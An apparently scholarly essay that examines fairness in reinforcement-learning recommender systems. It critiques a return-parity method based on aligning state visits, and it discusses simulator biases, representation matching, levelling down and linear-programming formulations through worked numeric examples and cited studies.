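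Chen and colleagues found that MovieLens and Netflix users gave higher ratings after a longer run of films they had liked, and lower ratings after a run of films they had not. Their simulator therefore adds α(c_p − c_n) to each reward, where c_p and c_n are the lengths of the current runs of positive and negative ratings. With α = 0.1, three positive ratings in a row add 0.3 to the next reward. But the pattern may partly reflect differences between people, because generous raters have longer positive runs and give the next film a higher rating even if no film affects their mood.

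The simulation also fits poorly with the theory behind the method. Everyone starts with an empty history, and the next state depends only on the present state, the item and the rating. If men and women with the same history were equally likely to give the next film any particular rating, a shared policy would lead both groups through the same states, and there would be no gap. Any gap under a shared policy must therefore come from differences in how the groups rate.

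Yet Chi and colleagues designed the algorithm for groups whose reward functions are nearly the same. Both can be true if small differences in ratings add up over a session, or if the groups' average ratings match but their spreads differ. For example, all the men might give a film three stars while half the women give it one star and the other half give it five. The average reward is 0 for both groups, but the women's histories differ from the men's. Chi and colleagues do not report how similar the groups' rewards were.

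### Ratings that a model made up

Because a fitted model supplies most of the rewards, its errors become part of the measured satisfaction. Such models usually predict ratings close to the average for people with few ratings. Suppose a woman would give an obscure film five stars, but the model has few of her ratings and predicts 3.8. The simulation then records a reward of 0.4 instead of 1. If this happens more often to women, who rated fewer films on average in MovieLens-1M, the simulation will show a gap even when the recommender serves both groups equally well. Errors in the other direction could hide a real gap.

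The recommender's task may also be easier than it would be with real people. The numbers that represent each item in the state come from matrix factorisation too, so the recommender's input describes films in much the same terms that the simulation uses to rate them.

*Interactive Recommender System via Knowledge Graph-enhanced Reinforcement Learning* gives an idea of how much of the data in such a simulation is estimated. In its book simulator, one recommender made 32 suggestions, and the average user liked about 28 of them. Those 28 were 0.7% of all the books the user would like, so the typical simulated reader would like roughly 4,000 of the 14,910 books, whereas the real data contain about eight interactions per reader. Chi and colleagues' data are less sparse because they keep only readers with at least 16 ratings, but their model must still estimate most of the ratings.

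*KuaiRec* (2022) tested filled-in ratings directly, using data from the short-video app Kuaishou. Researchers arranged for 1,411 users to see nearly all of 3,327 videos, so they knew almost every reaction. They then hid part of the data, filled the gaps by matrix factorisation, and checked whether eight conversational recommenders, which can ask questions as well as suggest items, still ranked in the correct order. They repeated this with nine amounts of visible data and three ways of choosing what stayed visible.

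Filling in the data helped only sometimes. The table shows how it changed the number of datasets on which a recommender was ranked incorrectly, across 24 combinations of recommender and sampling method.

| Measure of success | Fewer wrong ranks | No change | More wrong ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations that succeed within 15 turns | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Average number of turns | 3 | 12 | 9 |

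*KuaiRec* concludes that the technique can recover the true ranking only in certain cases where the biases in the data are not serious. It did not compare demographic groups, so its results do not show whether a measured gender or age gap would be too large or too small.

Correcting the biases is difficult with these datasets because researchers cannot easily check whether a correction has worked without ratings for randomly selected items. According to *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021), popularity bias and positivity bias (an excess of items that users already like) are common in simulators built from logged data. *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* (2022) uses a simulator intended to remove such biases. It is built on two other datasets, Yahoo! R3 and Coat, which the researchers chose because they knew of no other public datasets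 with test ratings for randomly selected items.

### Do ratings measure satisfaction?

Groups can use the same rating scale differently, so even a complete table of genuine ratings would have the same weakness as "like" taps. Suppose men and women enjoy their films equally, but women give half a star less for the same enjoyment. Each reward is then 0.25 lower for women, which adds up to a gap of 8 over 32 recommendations with no discounting, on a scale from −32 to 32. To close that gap, the service would have to give women films they enjoy more than men enjoy theirs. Chi and colleagues do not test whether their groups use the scale in the same way.

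The order of ratings on MovieLens reveals little about the order in which people watched the films, and it cannot show how their tastes changed. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, studied 24,812 people who used the site between 2015 and 2018. About 49% entered all their ratings on a single day, and about 86% finished within five days. Users were mostly recalling films they had already seen, prompted by the site's suggestions.

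MovieLens-1M comes from an earlier version of the site, so those percentages may not apply to it, but the basic difficulty probably does. A rating records what someone thought of a film they had chosen to watch, perhaps years before, but the simulation treats it as a reaction to a film the recommender has just chosen mid-session. Fan and colleagues advise researchers to test on a variety of datasets rather than MovieLens alone. Adding Book-Crossing helps somewhat, but that test also relies on ratings and filled-in values.

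The measured return is therefore only an indirect measure of what users experience, because it uses predicted ratings in place of real ones and ratings in place of satisfaction. Rampisela (2025) notes in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that most research on recommender fairness relies on offline measures as a proxy, and that researchers often adopt them without analysing their limits.

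### Newer evidence on offline tests

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, asked whether the recommenders that do best in ordinary tests on sparse ratings also do best in tests with much fuller feedback. They trained 97 versions of standard recommenders on 32 million MovieLens ratings and ranked them twice, first with an ordinary offline test and then using 51 MovieLens users' stated interest in a large pool of films.

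They compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of recommenders, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. For lists of ten films in which users were very interested, the best test design scored only 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs. The highest value for any film comparison was 0.43, or about 71% of pairs. On the Kuaishou videos, every value was negative, from −0.17 to −0.59, so the ordinary test tended to rank the worse recommenders higher.

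Parajuli and colleagues suggest that treating watch time as a rating may partly explain their video result. They also did not test reinforcement learning or gaps between groups. Their results mainly give reason to distrust small differences between methods, such as the slightly higher return with MMD than with the Wasserstein distance. There is less reason to doubt that the gap and the return fall together, because this happens within each method as alignment becomes more frequent.

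Researchers continue to use similar simulations. *Contrastive Representation for Interactive Recommendation* (2024) says that a dataset can hardly reflect long-term satisfaction, yet one of its two test environments is a simulator based on MovieLens-1M. *Maximum In-Support Return Modeling for Dynamic Recommendation with Language Model Prior* (2025) uses matrix factorisation to predict missing reactions, but also runs a test on a separate simulator of online shoppers.

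Some newer simulators use a large language model to play the user. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey, describes simulated users with memories, whose satisfaction and fatigue affect whether they continue a session. Such users would supply some of the behaviour missing from the film and book tests, but the results can depend on which model plays them. In *SimRec* (2026), a study of product search and recommendation, replacing Qwen3.6-Plus with Kimi-K2.6 raised the share of relevant products found in the top 100 by 0.78 percentage points but lowered the share of cases with a relevant product in first place by 1.66 points. Replacing Qwen3.6-Plus with GLM-5.1 improved both measures. A fairness test would also need to check whether the language model imitates men and women, or younger and older people, equally well.

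Repeating the return-parity experiments with other rating models, or with real users, would be a more direct check. Chi and colleagues released their code, but no one appears to have published an independent replication or used the algorithm as a baseline in later recommender research. The closest outside evidence comes from resource-allocation simulations by Deng and colleagues, where a similar method also narrowed the gap and lowered overall performance.

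## Does matching learned features equalise what users receive?

Matching learned features does not guarantee equal returns. Chi and colleagues proved a bound that concerns the states users visit, but their algorithm matches features that two neural networks compute from those states. The networks can give both groups the same features even when one group stays engaged and the other gets bored. The gaps in returns shrank in the film and book tests, but the bound alone cannot explain why.

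### A distance of zero with the same gap

In the engaged/bored example, where recommendations have no effect, suppose both feature extractors output 0 for every state. The groups' features are then identical, so the Wasserstein-1 distance and the MMD are both zero. But group A still spends 85.9% of its discounted time engaged and group B 75.3%, so the return gap remains 1.06.

Repeating the proof of the bound with features in place of states shows what goes wrong. Let ν₀ and ν₁ be the distributions of the two groups' features, and let r̃₀(h) and r̃₁(h) be the average rewards that the groups earn when their feature is h. Then

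(1 − γ)(η₀ − η₁) = E_ν₀[r̃₀ − r̃₁] + (E_ν₀[r̃₁] − E_ν₁[r̃₁]).

Matching the features removes only the part in brackets. The other part is the difference in the reward that the same feature yields in each group. With constant extractors, the single feature yields 0.859 in group A and 0.753 in group B. Dividing the difference of 0.106 by 1 − γ gives the whole gap of 1.06. The bound therefore carries over to features only if the same feature yields the same reward in both groups.

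Extractors can also shrink the distance without losing any information. If they multiply every feature by 0.01, the Wasserstein-1 distance falls a hundredfold, but the Q-network can multiply its first-layer weights by 100 and leave every recommendation unchanged. A falling distance during training is therefore weak evidence that the groups have become more alike. The greater overlap in Chi and colleagues' plots is better evidence, because shrinking all the features equally would not produce it.

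Each group has its own extractor, so the bound's policy term can also stay above zero even when the feature distance is zero. If the groups get different items in 10% of the states visited, this term adds 2 to the bound at γ = 0.9 and R = 1.

The replay buffer includes states from older policies and weights early and late states equally. In a session of 32 recommendations at γ = 0.9, the second half accounts for about 16% of the discounted weight but half of the buffer's states. Training could match the groups late in the session and leave a difference in the early steps, which matter most to the return.

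### Known limits of matched representations

Researchers had already found similar problems in domain adaptation, where a model learns from labelled examples in a source setting and must work in a target setting where it has no labels. A common approach is to learn features that have the same distribution in both settings. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out that a constant function achieves this perfectly but is useless. Han Zhao later co-wrote the return-parity paper.

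They also give a counterexample in which the features keep all the information within each setting. Source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 otherwise. Target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 otherwise. A simple rule that assigns 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, labels every point correctly.

Moving the source points up by 1 and the target points down by 1 spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so they match exactly. But the source point −0.2, with label 1, and the target point 1.8, with label 0, both become 0.8. Any rule that is right about a feature in one setting is wrong about it in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

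Each setting here has its own transformation, just as each user group has its own extractor. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that using separate transformations does not avoid the problem when labels are distributed differently in the two settings. In their tests on images of handwritten and photographed digits, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept rising. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that even when the task is solvable, learned features may predict better in the source setting than in the target.

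*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) studies a case closer to recommendation, in which the model has labels for both groups. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of each group whose true label is 1. If the groups' features match exactly, any predictor that uses only those features predicts 1 for the same share q of each group. Its error rate is at least |p₀ − q| in group 0 and at least |p₁ − q| in group 1, so the two error rates add up to at least |p₀ − p₁|.

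The test used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. A second network tried to guess each person's gender from the learned features, and training penalised features that made this easy. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000, so if the features were exactly matched across genders, the predictor's error rates for men and women would add up to at least 0.197.

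| Weight on matching | Overall error | Difference in error, men and women | Difference in share predicted to earn $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

The difference in error is a one-step return gap. At the highest weight, this gap was almost as large as without matching, while the overall error was 28% higher. The results have no error bars, so the small changes in the gap may be due to chance, but matching clearly equalised the predictions.

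Zhao and Gordon also prove when matching does lead to equal accuracy. The difference in error between the groups is at most the sum of the label noise, the distance between the groups' features, and the difference between the best predictions for each group. Matching removes only the distance, so it works when the labels contain little noise and the best prediction from the same features is the same in both groups.

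The loss of accuracy comes from matching features, not from requiring equal accuracy across groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect predictor is equally accurate for both groups even when their true shares of positive outcomes differ.

A similar limit applies to a recommender's value estimates. If the features match exactly, the shared Q-network predicts the same average value for both groups. In the engaged/bored example, the true average value of the states visited is 8.37 for group A and 7.20 for group B, so the average errors for the two groups must add up to at least 1.18. These errors reduce the return only if they change which item ranks first. Overestimating every item by 0.6 would not change any recommendation.

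### Why the method can still work

The best reply to these objections is that Chi and colleagues' method learns from both groups' rewards. If the extractors became constant, the engaged state would still yield a reward of 1 and the bored state 0, so the next model update could reduce the Q-network's error by separating the states again. A model trained with labels from both settings could likewise detect the conflict in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample.

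The shared Q-network also gives each feature a single estimate per item. If a feature goes with high returns for men and low returns for women, that estimate must be wrong for at least one group. Alternating between model updates and alignment therefore favours features that match across groups and imply the same expected returns for each. The narrower gaps in the film and book tests are consistent with this explanation.

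Even a Q-network that makes no errors does not guarantee equal returns, though. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that each state has only one item to recommend. Users in group A get a reward of 1.5 from the first item and 0.5 from every later one. Users in group B get 0 from the first and 1 from every later one. Let the feature be the return that the user can still expect:

| | Feature at first step | Feature at later steps | Return |
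|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Group B | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At γ = 0.5, the first step has half of the discounted weight, so each group spends half its discounted time at feature 1 and half at feature 2. The groups' feature distributions match exactly, and a Q-network that outputs the feature is always right, but the gap in long-term return is still 1. At feature 2, group A earns 1.5 immediately and group B earns 1, although both can expect the same discounted return from that point.

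One possible remedy is to also train the extractors to predict the immediate reward. Features that did this accurately for both groups would satisfy the condition the bound requires. The bisimulation distance used by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues is stricter because it also compares later rewards.

Levelling down could also explain the narrower gaps. Measuring the distance between the groups' actual states before and after alignment would help to show whether users' visits had become more alike. Chi and colleagues calculated their MMD from the learned features, so it cannot show this.

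### When the groups want different things

Two groups can have equal returns without equal visits, as the comedy and drama viewers do, and matching their visits can then make both groups worse off. Suppose group 0 loves thrillers and group 1 loves romances. A film from a group's favourite genre gives a reward of 1, a film from the other genre gives 0.4, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If everyone always gets their favourite genre, both groups have a return of 10.

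Exact matching rules this out. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the items that the shared Q-network ranks first do too, so both groups get the same share of thrillers. The last column of the table assumes that group 0 makes up 80% of users.

| Recommendations | Return, group 0 | Return, group 1 | Gap | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's favourite | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
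| Half thrillers for everyone | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Only thrillers for everyone | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8.8 |

Recommending half thrillers lowers both groups' returns by 3 without closing a gap, since there was none. The last row is worse for group 1. A service that maximised the average return while keeping recommendations equal would choose that row's mix, creating a gap of 6. If the groups counted equally in training, every mix of genres would have an average return of 7, so maximising the average would not favour the mix with no gap.

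Chi and colleagues assume that the groups' rewards are nearly the same, which excludes this example. A platform could satisfy the assumption by including each user's taste in the state, since a thriller fan enjoys thrillers equally in either group. The groups would then visit different states because one has a larger share of thriller fans. Their visits could become equal only if the recommendations changed what people like.

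### Steering one group's tastes towards the other's

A recommender that maximises long-term reward may have an incentive to manipulate users' preferences so that it earns more reward later, which Zhang and Wang describe as "user tampering". A news service, for example, might polarise readers early on because polarised readers engage more with later recommendations. They note that this becomes a fairness problem if it affects some users more than others, and they regard how to handle both problems together as an open question.

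De Pasquale and colleagues give a simple model of how recommendations could change tastes. A user's interest in a topic is a number x between 0 and 1, and each recommendation has a position r on the same scale. After each recommendation, interest moves towards r:

x ← (1 − α)x + αr.

The platform shows r = 1 to users whose interest is above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. Group 1 starts with interest between 0.5 and 0.7, and group 2 with interest between 0.3 and 0.5. The groups' average interest differs by only 0.2 at first, but interest drifts to 1 in group 1 and to 0 in group 2.

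In the same model, a platform could narrow the return gap by changing users' tastes. De Pasquale and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that engagement is proportional to x × r. With this product as the reward, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the platform's rule gives group 1 a return of 7.89 and group 2 a return of 0. If the platform shows r = 1 to everyone, group 2's interest also climbs towards 1 and its return rises to 6.84. The gap falls to 1.05, overall engagement rises, and the groups' states become more alike.

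This clearly improves return parity, but it does so by pulling group 2 towards the interests of group 1. The return measures how much people enjoy what they see at the time, regardless of what they wanted at the start.

The model exaggerates the effect because it has only one topic and gives no reward for respecting a user's lack of interest. De Pasquale and colleagues also caution that people sometimes engage with content that offends them, which the formula does not account for. The film and book experiments cannot show whether alignment steers real tastes, because their simulated users' tastes never change. The nearest evidence is a simulation by Mansoury and colleagues in which women's recorded profiles moved towards an average dominated by men, but repeated retraining caused that shift.

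De Pasquale and colleagues discuss two ways to limit such drift. The platform can replace some recommendations with random ones. In their simulation, doing this 20% of the time kept opinions away from the extremes and made the groups diverge less, although more randomness meant less engagement. The platform can also guarantee every user a minimum exposure to each kind of content, then pick the most relevant items that meet this requirement. This second method limits what the platform shows but doesn't require men and women to end up in the same states.

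### Putting limits on the visits themselves

If a platform does want to control where users spend their time, it can constrain visits to actual states instead of learned features. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a general method. They define the density of a state, N^π(s), as its discounted number of visits, which is its share in the visitation distribution divided by 1 − γ. The problem is then to

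maximise η^π, subject to L(s) ≤ N^π(s) ≤ U(s) for every state s,

where L and U are limits that the designer chooses.

The method turns the limits into adjustments to the reward. Each state has a bonus σ₋(s) and a penalty σ₊(s), both zero at first. Training repeats four steps:

1. Replace each reward r with r + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s), and train a policy with any standard method.
2. Run the policy and estimate the densities. With n sessions, each visit at step t adds γᵗ/n to the density of the state visited.
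3. Raise the penalty in states visited too often, and lower it elsewhere: σ₊ ← max(0, σ₊ + α(N − U)).
4. Raise the bonus in states visited too rarely, and lower it elsewhere: σ₋ ← max(0, σ₋ + α(L − N)).

The loop stops when the policy satisfies every limit and bonuses and penalties remain only for limits it meets exactly. Qin and colleagues prove that the method comes close to the best solution even if each round of training is slightly imperfect. The policy can still break the limits early in training, which would matter on a live service.

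In the engaged/bored example, the density of the bored state is 1.41 for group A and 2.47 for group B. If the platform sets 1.41 as group B's upper limit and α = 0.1, the first round adds a penalty of 0.106 to every bored step. The policy would begin to favour items that kept people engaged, but this example has none, so the penalty grows in every round and the loop never ends. Unlike the constant extractors, this method does not report success when users' visits have not changed.

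Qin and colleagues tested the method on simulated vehicles, robots, a motor and crop-spraying drones. In a model of Manhattan with 137 charging stations, the method kept the number of electric vehicles at the stations within the limits, while three older methods exceeded them. One of these was constrained policy optimisation, which Chi and colleagues could not get to converge.

### From one system to two groups

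Aligning the state visits of two user groups requires a limit that links them, such as |μ₀(s) − μ₁(s)| ≤ δ for every state. *Duality between density function and value function* (2019) extends density constraints to several MDPs that share such limits, as this problem requires. It assumes a known model of how states change, but a recommender usually has to learn this from data.

A simpler option is to use one group's state visits as a target for the other's. State marginal matching, the subject of *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019), looks for the policy whose state distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from a target. According to *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), the target need not be achievable, because the policy gets as close as it can. The same paper notes that different policies can produce the same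 state distribution. Two groups could therefore visit the same states equally often and still receive different items and rewards there.

Constraints on the occupancy measure avoid this problem because they cover actions as well as states. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes the constraint ‖ρ − ρ̂‖ ≤ ε, which keeps a policy's occupancy measure ρ close to a reference ρ̂. That paper takes the reference from an expert's behaviour, but it could come from another group's. Such problems are manageable when there are few states, because the return is linear in ρ and the set of achievable occupancy measures is convex (it contains every mixture of its members). *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) explains that the policy can then be computed directly from the solution, with the probability of action a in state s equal to ρ(s, a) divided by the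 sum of ρ over all actions in s.

*Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses a direct constraint for fairness, requiring a policy to spend at least a chosen share of time in each state. In one example, a company wants its workforce to be diverse most of the time. The state in this example describes the whole workforce, so the method does not compare separate groups of people. The tests use simulated data.

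Ghalme and colleagues also show that such a requirement can be impossible to meet. To guarantee a solution, they add an action that moves the system to a random state. A recommender has no such action because it cannot make a bored user engaged at will.

The closest work on groups of people is *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike and Valera, 2023). Rateike and Valera model how decisions change people's features and search for a fixed policy that leads the population to a chosen fair state from any starting state. They then examine how each group's distribution changes along the way. No one appears to have tested direct limits on state visits with a recommender's gender or age groups.

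The number of dimensions is a major obstacle. For continuous states, Qin and colleagues estimate densities by averaging over nearby samples. Under standard assumptions, the squared error of such an estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4 + d)), where n is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. Halving the squared error therefore takes about 3.4 times as much data for the three numbers that describe an electric vehicle, and about 8.4 million times as much for the 88 numbers in Chi and colleagues' film states.

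A platform could instead limit a few summary quantities, such as the share of sessions that end early. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) gives a method for this, which records several measurements at each step and looks for a mixture of policies that keeps the discounted totals of those measurements within a chosen convex set. The platform would have to decide which measurements matter to users, but it would no longer need to make every part of the groups' experience alike.

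## When is parity possible, and who pays for it?

Some pairs of groups cannot have equal returns under any policies. Chi and colleagues prove this with two states that users never leave. One yields a reward of c(1 − γ) at every step and the other yields nothing. If group 0 starts in the first state and group 1 in the second, their returns are c and 0 whatever the platform recommends. For example, if c = 10 and γ = 0.9, an engaged group 0 yields a reward of 1 at every step, a bored group 1 yields none, and their returns differ by 10.

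Parity is often possible because most services have some influence over what users experience, but someone usually loses from it. If each group has its own policy and the platform plans perfectly, parity lowers the better-off group's return and leaves the worse-off group's return unchanged. If the groups must share a policy, the worse-off group can gain.

### A linear programme for parity

If a platform knows the rewards and transitions and there are few states, it can use linear programming to find the best policies that keep the gap in returns between groups within a set limit. Linear programming is a standard way to maximise a weighted sum under linear constraints.

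Let x_g(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a user in group g receives recommendation a in state s. This is the group's occupancy measure divided by 1 − γ. Let p_g(s) be the share of the group that starts in s, and T_g the group's transition probabilities. For every state s, the counts must satisfy

Σₐ x_g(s, a) = p_g(s) + γ Σ T_g(s | s′, a′) x_g(s′, a′),

where the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The left side is the total of discounted visits to s. The right side adds the users who start there to those who arrive from the step before. No count may be negative.

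A group's return, η_g = Σ r_g(s, a) x_g(s, a), is linear in these counts, so the full problem is to

maximise λη₀ + (1 − λ)η₁, subject to −ε ≤ η₀ − η₁ ≤ ε

and the count equations for both groups. The solution's counts determine each group's policy.

In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Satija, Lazaric and colleagues give a version for fixed-length sessions and any number of groups, and prove that it finds the best policy within the limit. Like Wen and colleagues' definition, it lets a platform maximise one reward while equalising another.

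The programme also shows when parity is possible. With separate policies, one group's counts do not restrict the other's. Any mixture of two valid sets of counts is valid too, so a group that can have a return of 5 or 9 can have any return in between. Its reachable returns form an interval from its lowest possible return, m_g, to its highest, M_g. Parity is possible exactly when the two intervals overlap or lie within ε of each other:

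m₀ ≤ M₁ + ε and m₁ ≤ M₀ + ε.

A platform can check whether parity is possible by solving four ordinary planning problems, one for each end of each interval. In Chi and colleagues' example, the intervals are the single points c and 0, so parity is impossible for any ε below c.

The test is often easy to pass because m_g is the return from the worst possible recommendations. In the engaged/bored example, where recommendations had no effect, the returns were fixed at 8.59 and 7.53. If the platform adds a dull item that keeps an engaged user in either group engaged with probability only 0.5, always showing it gives a return of 5.5. The intervals then become 5.5 to 8.59 for group A and 5.5 to 7.53 for group B. Exact parity is now possible, but only because the platform can lower group A's return by showing the dull item.

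### Two faults in the published condition

Chi and colleagues also state a condition, Proposition 3.2, under which the policies that give each group its highest return should satisfy parity. It uses non-negative dual variables: count-like numbers ρ̂₀ and ρ̂₁ for the two groups, and prices b₀ and b₁ on the limit to the gap. For every choice of these variables, some state s must satisfy

Σₐ ρ̂₀(s, a) − γ Σ T₀(s | s′, a′) ρ̂₀(s′, a′) > (b₀ − b₁) p₀(s),

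along with a matching inequality for group 1 and a third inequality,

Σ (r₀ρ̂₀ + r₁ρ̂₁) ≤ (b₀ + b₁)ε.

As printed, the condition fails for every pair of groups, because setting every dual variable to zero turns the first inequality into 0 > 0.

The error comes from a logical step in the proof. Chi and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that a set of linear inequalities has a solution if no dual variables satisfy a certain list of requirements all at once. For each choice of dual variables, only one requirement has to fail, but the proposition requires all three kinds to fail together. The proposition is still false under a looser reading, in which a single suitable choice of dual variables is enough. Setting b₀ = b₁ and making both very large gives such a choice even in the example where parity is impossible.

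Correcting the logic exposes another fault. The proof looks for values v(s) that satisfy

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every state and action. The highest values that any policy attains satisfy these inequalities, but so do larger values that no policy attains. In the impossibility example, v = c in both states passes every test and gives a gap of zero, although a user in the second state never earns anything. In any pair of MDPs, adding a constant to the worse-off group's values can close the gap on paper in the same way. The corrected condition would therefore always hold, so it would reveal nothing either.

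These inequalities work in ordinary planning because the programme minimises v, which brings it down to the true best value. Here, the limit on the gap can stop the worse-off group's values from falling that far. If group 0's best attainable return, M₀, exceeds group 1's, M₁, by more than ε, the programme gives returns of M₀ for group 0 and M₀ − ε for group 1. Their total is higher than without the limit, which is impossible because a constraint cannot raise the best attainable total.

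Neither fault affects the impossibility example, the bound on the gap or the alignment algorithm. The groups' best policies satisfy parity exactly when |M₀ − M₁| ≤ ε, which answers the question the proposition addresses.

### With separate policies, the better-off group pays

Suppose that parity is possible, that both groups have some weight in the objective, and that group 0's best return, M₀, exceeds group 1's, M₁, by more than ε. Without a limit on the gap, separate policies give each group its best return. When the gap is limited to ε, the best policies still give group 1 M₁ but give group 0 only M₁ + ε.

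No policy can give group 1 more than M₁, so η₁ ≤ M₁. The limit on the gap then requires η₀ ≤ η₁ + ε ≤ M₁ + ε. Both returns can reach these upper bounds at once, because M₁ + ε lies inside group 0's interval and the two groups have separate policies. Any other pair of returns within the gap limit lowers at least one return and raises neither, so it has a lower weighted total.

This is levelling down, because the limit lowers group 0's return by M₀ − M₁ − ε without raising group 1's. The overall return falls by λ(M₀ − M₁ − ε), where λ is group 0's share of users.

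In the engaged/bored service with the dull item, exact parity lowers group A's return from 8.59 to 7.53 without raising group B's, which stays at 7.53. The platform can reach parity by showing engaged users in group A the dull item a quarter of the time. Their chance of staying engaged then falls to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as group B's. The two groups then visit the engaged and bored states equally often, so state visitation alignment has fully succeeded.

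Satija and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simulated maze, where small agents could take a short route through a narrow opening but large ones had to go the long way round. Methods that limited the gap in returns held back the small agents' learning until the large ones reached the goal consistently. The researchers say that raising the worse-performing group's returns would have been ideal, and suggest changing the environment. In the maze, that could mean widening the opening. A film service might buy more films that the worse-off group would enjoy, which would raise M₁.

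Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe the same problem in prediction. They imagine a cancer-screening system that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can flag more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also produces more false alarms. Once they reach the limit of acceptable accuracy, they can shrink the gap further only by missing more cancers among white patients.

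In that example, Black patients gain before the levelling down begins because the original system maximised accuracy rather than the share of cancers caught. A recommender with a separate, optimal policy for each group allows no such initial gain, since it already maximises the quantity that parity compares. The proof fails when the quantity maximised differs from the quantity compared. If a platform maximises advertising revenue and parity applies to satisfaction, the limit can force the platform to serve the less satisfied group better.

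### With a shared policy, the worse-off group can gain

A two-item example shows the difference. Group A makes up 80% of users, and each user gets one recommendation. Item X gives a reward of 1 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Item Y gives 0.6 in group A and 0.7 in group B.

If everyone gets X with probability q and Y otherwise, the average rewards are

A: 0.6 + 0.4q, and B: 0.7 − 0.3q.

The average over all users is 0.62 + 0.26q, which is highest when everyone gets X (q = 1). Exact parity requires 0.6 + 0.4q = 0.7 − 0.3q, so q = 1/7 and both groups get about 0.657. A group-aware policy can instead give each group its favourite item.

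| Policy | Group A | Group B | Gap | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no limit | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| Shared, exact parity | 0.657 | 0.657 | 0 | 0.657 |
| Group-aware, no limit | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.94 |
| Group-aware, exact parity | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 |

Under a shared policy, parity raises group B's return by 0.257 and lowers group A's by 0.343. The groups want different items and the policy had favored group A, so parity transfers return from A to B rather than only lowering A's. Letting the policy use group membership raises B's return even more without lowering A's. Adding exact parity to this group-aware policy then lowers A's return by 0.3 and doesn't change B's.

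The gap alone doesn't reliably show which policy is better. When the gap is limited to 0.3, the best shared policy gives A 0.829 and B 0.529. The group-aware policy has the same gap, but both groups do better under it.

The shared parity policy is also randomized, showing X to one user in seven. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that such policies can be hard to explain to practitioners because they leave part of the decision to a random-number generator.

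Over a longer session, a group-blind policy can learn what a user likes without knowing the user's group. It could show X first, keep showing X if the reward is 1, and otherwise switch permanently to Y. At γ = 0.9, this gives returns of 10 for group A and 6.7 for group B, close to the 10 and 7 of the group-aware policy. Real groups overlap far more in their tastes, so a policy would learn less from a single reaction. But because of that overlap, a policy that adapts to individuals may serve people better than one that treats everyone in a group alike.

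*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) studies a single policy that must work under several possible sets of transitions and rewards. Policies that use the full history can in principle beat those that use only the current state, but in the paper's tests, existing algorithms for history-based policies did worse than a new method that used only the current state.

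Finding the best shared policy can also be hard. If the groups have the same starting states and transitions and differ only in their rewards, one set of counts describes both and the linear programme still works. If their transitions differ, each group has its own counts, and requiring the same policy for both makes the problem nonlinear.

Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that maximising the worse of two outcomes in this setting is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. In one version of the proof, each choice a policy makes decides which of two groups takes a given penalty. Minimising the larger total means splitting a list of numbers into two piles as evenly as possible, a classic hard problem. Exact parity without randomness is possible only if the piles can be equal, which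 is also hard to determine. Tossing a coin for each choice would equalise the expected penalties, so Li adds a further penalty that disappears only when the policy does not randomise. Li also constructs a case in which every small change makes a policy worse although a much better policy exists, so gradual training can stop at the worse policy.

### When alignment could still help the worse-off group

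Chi and colleagues' algorithm uses a separate feature extractor for each group, so its policies are closer to separate than to shared. The levelling-down proof is therefore a serious concern for the algorithm, but the proof assumes perfect optimisation. In real training, a group's return can end up well below its best, which leaves room to raise it.

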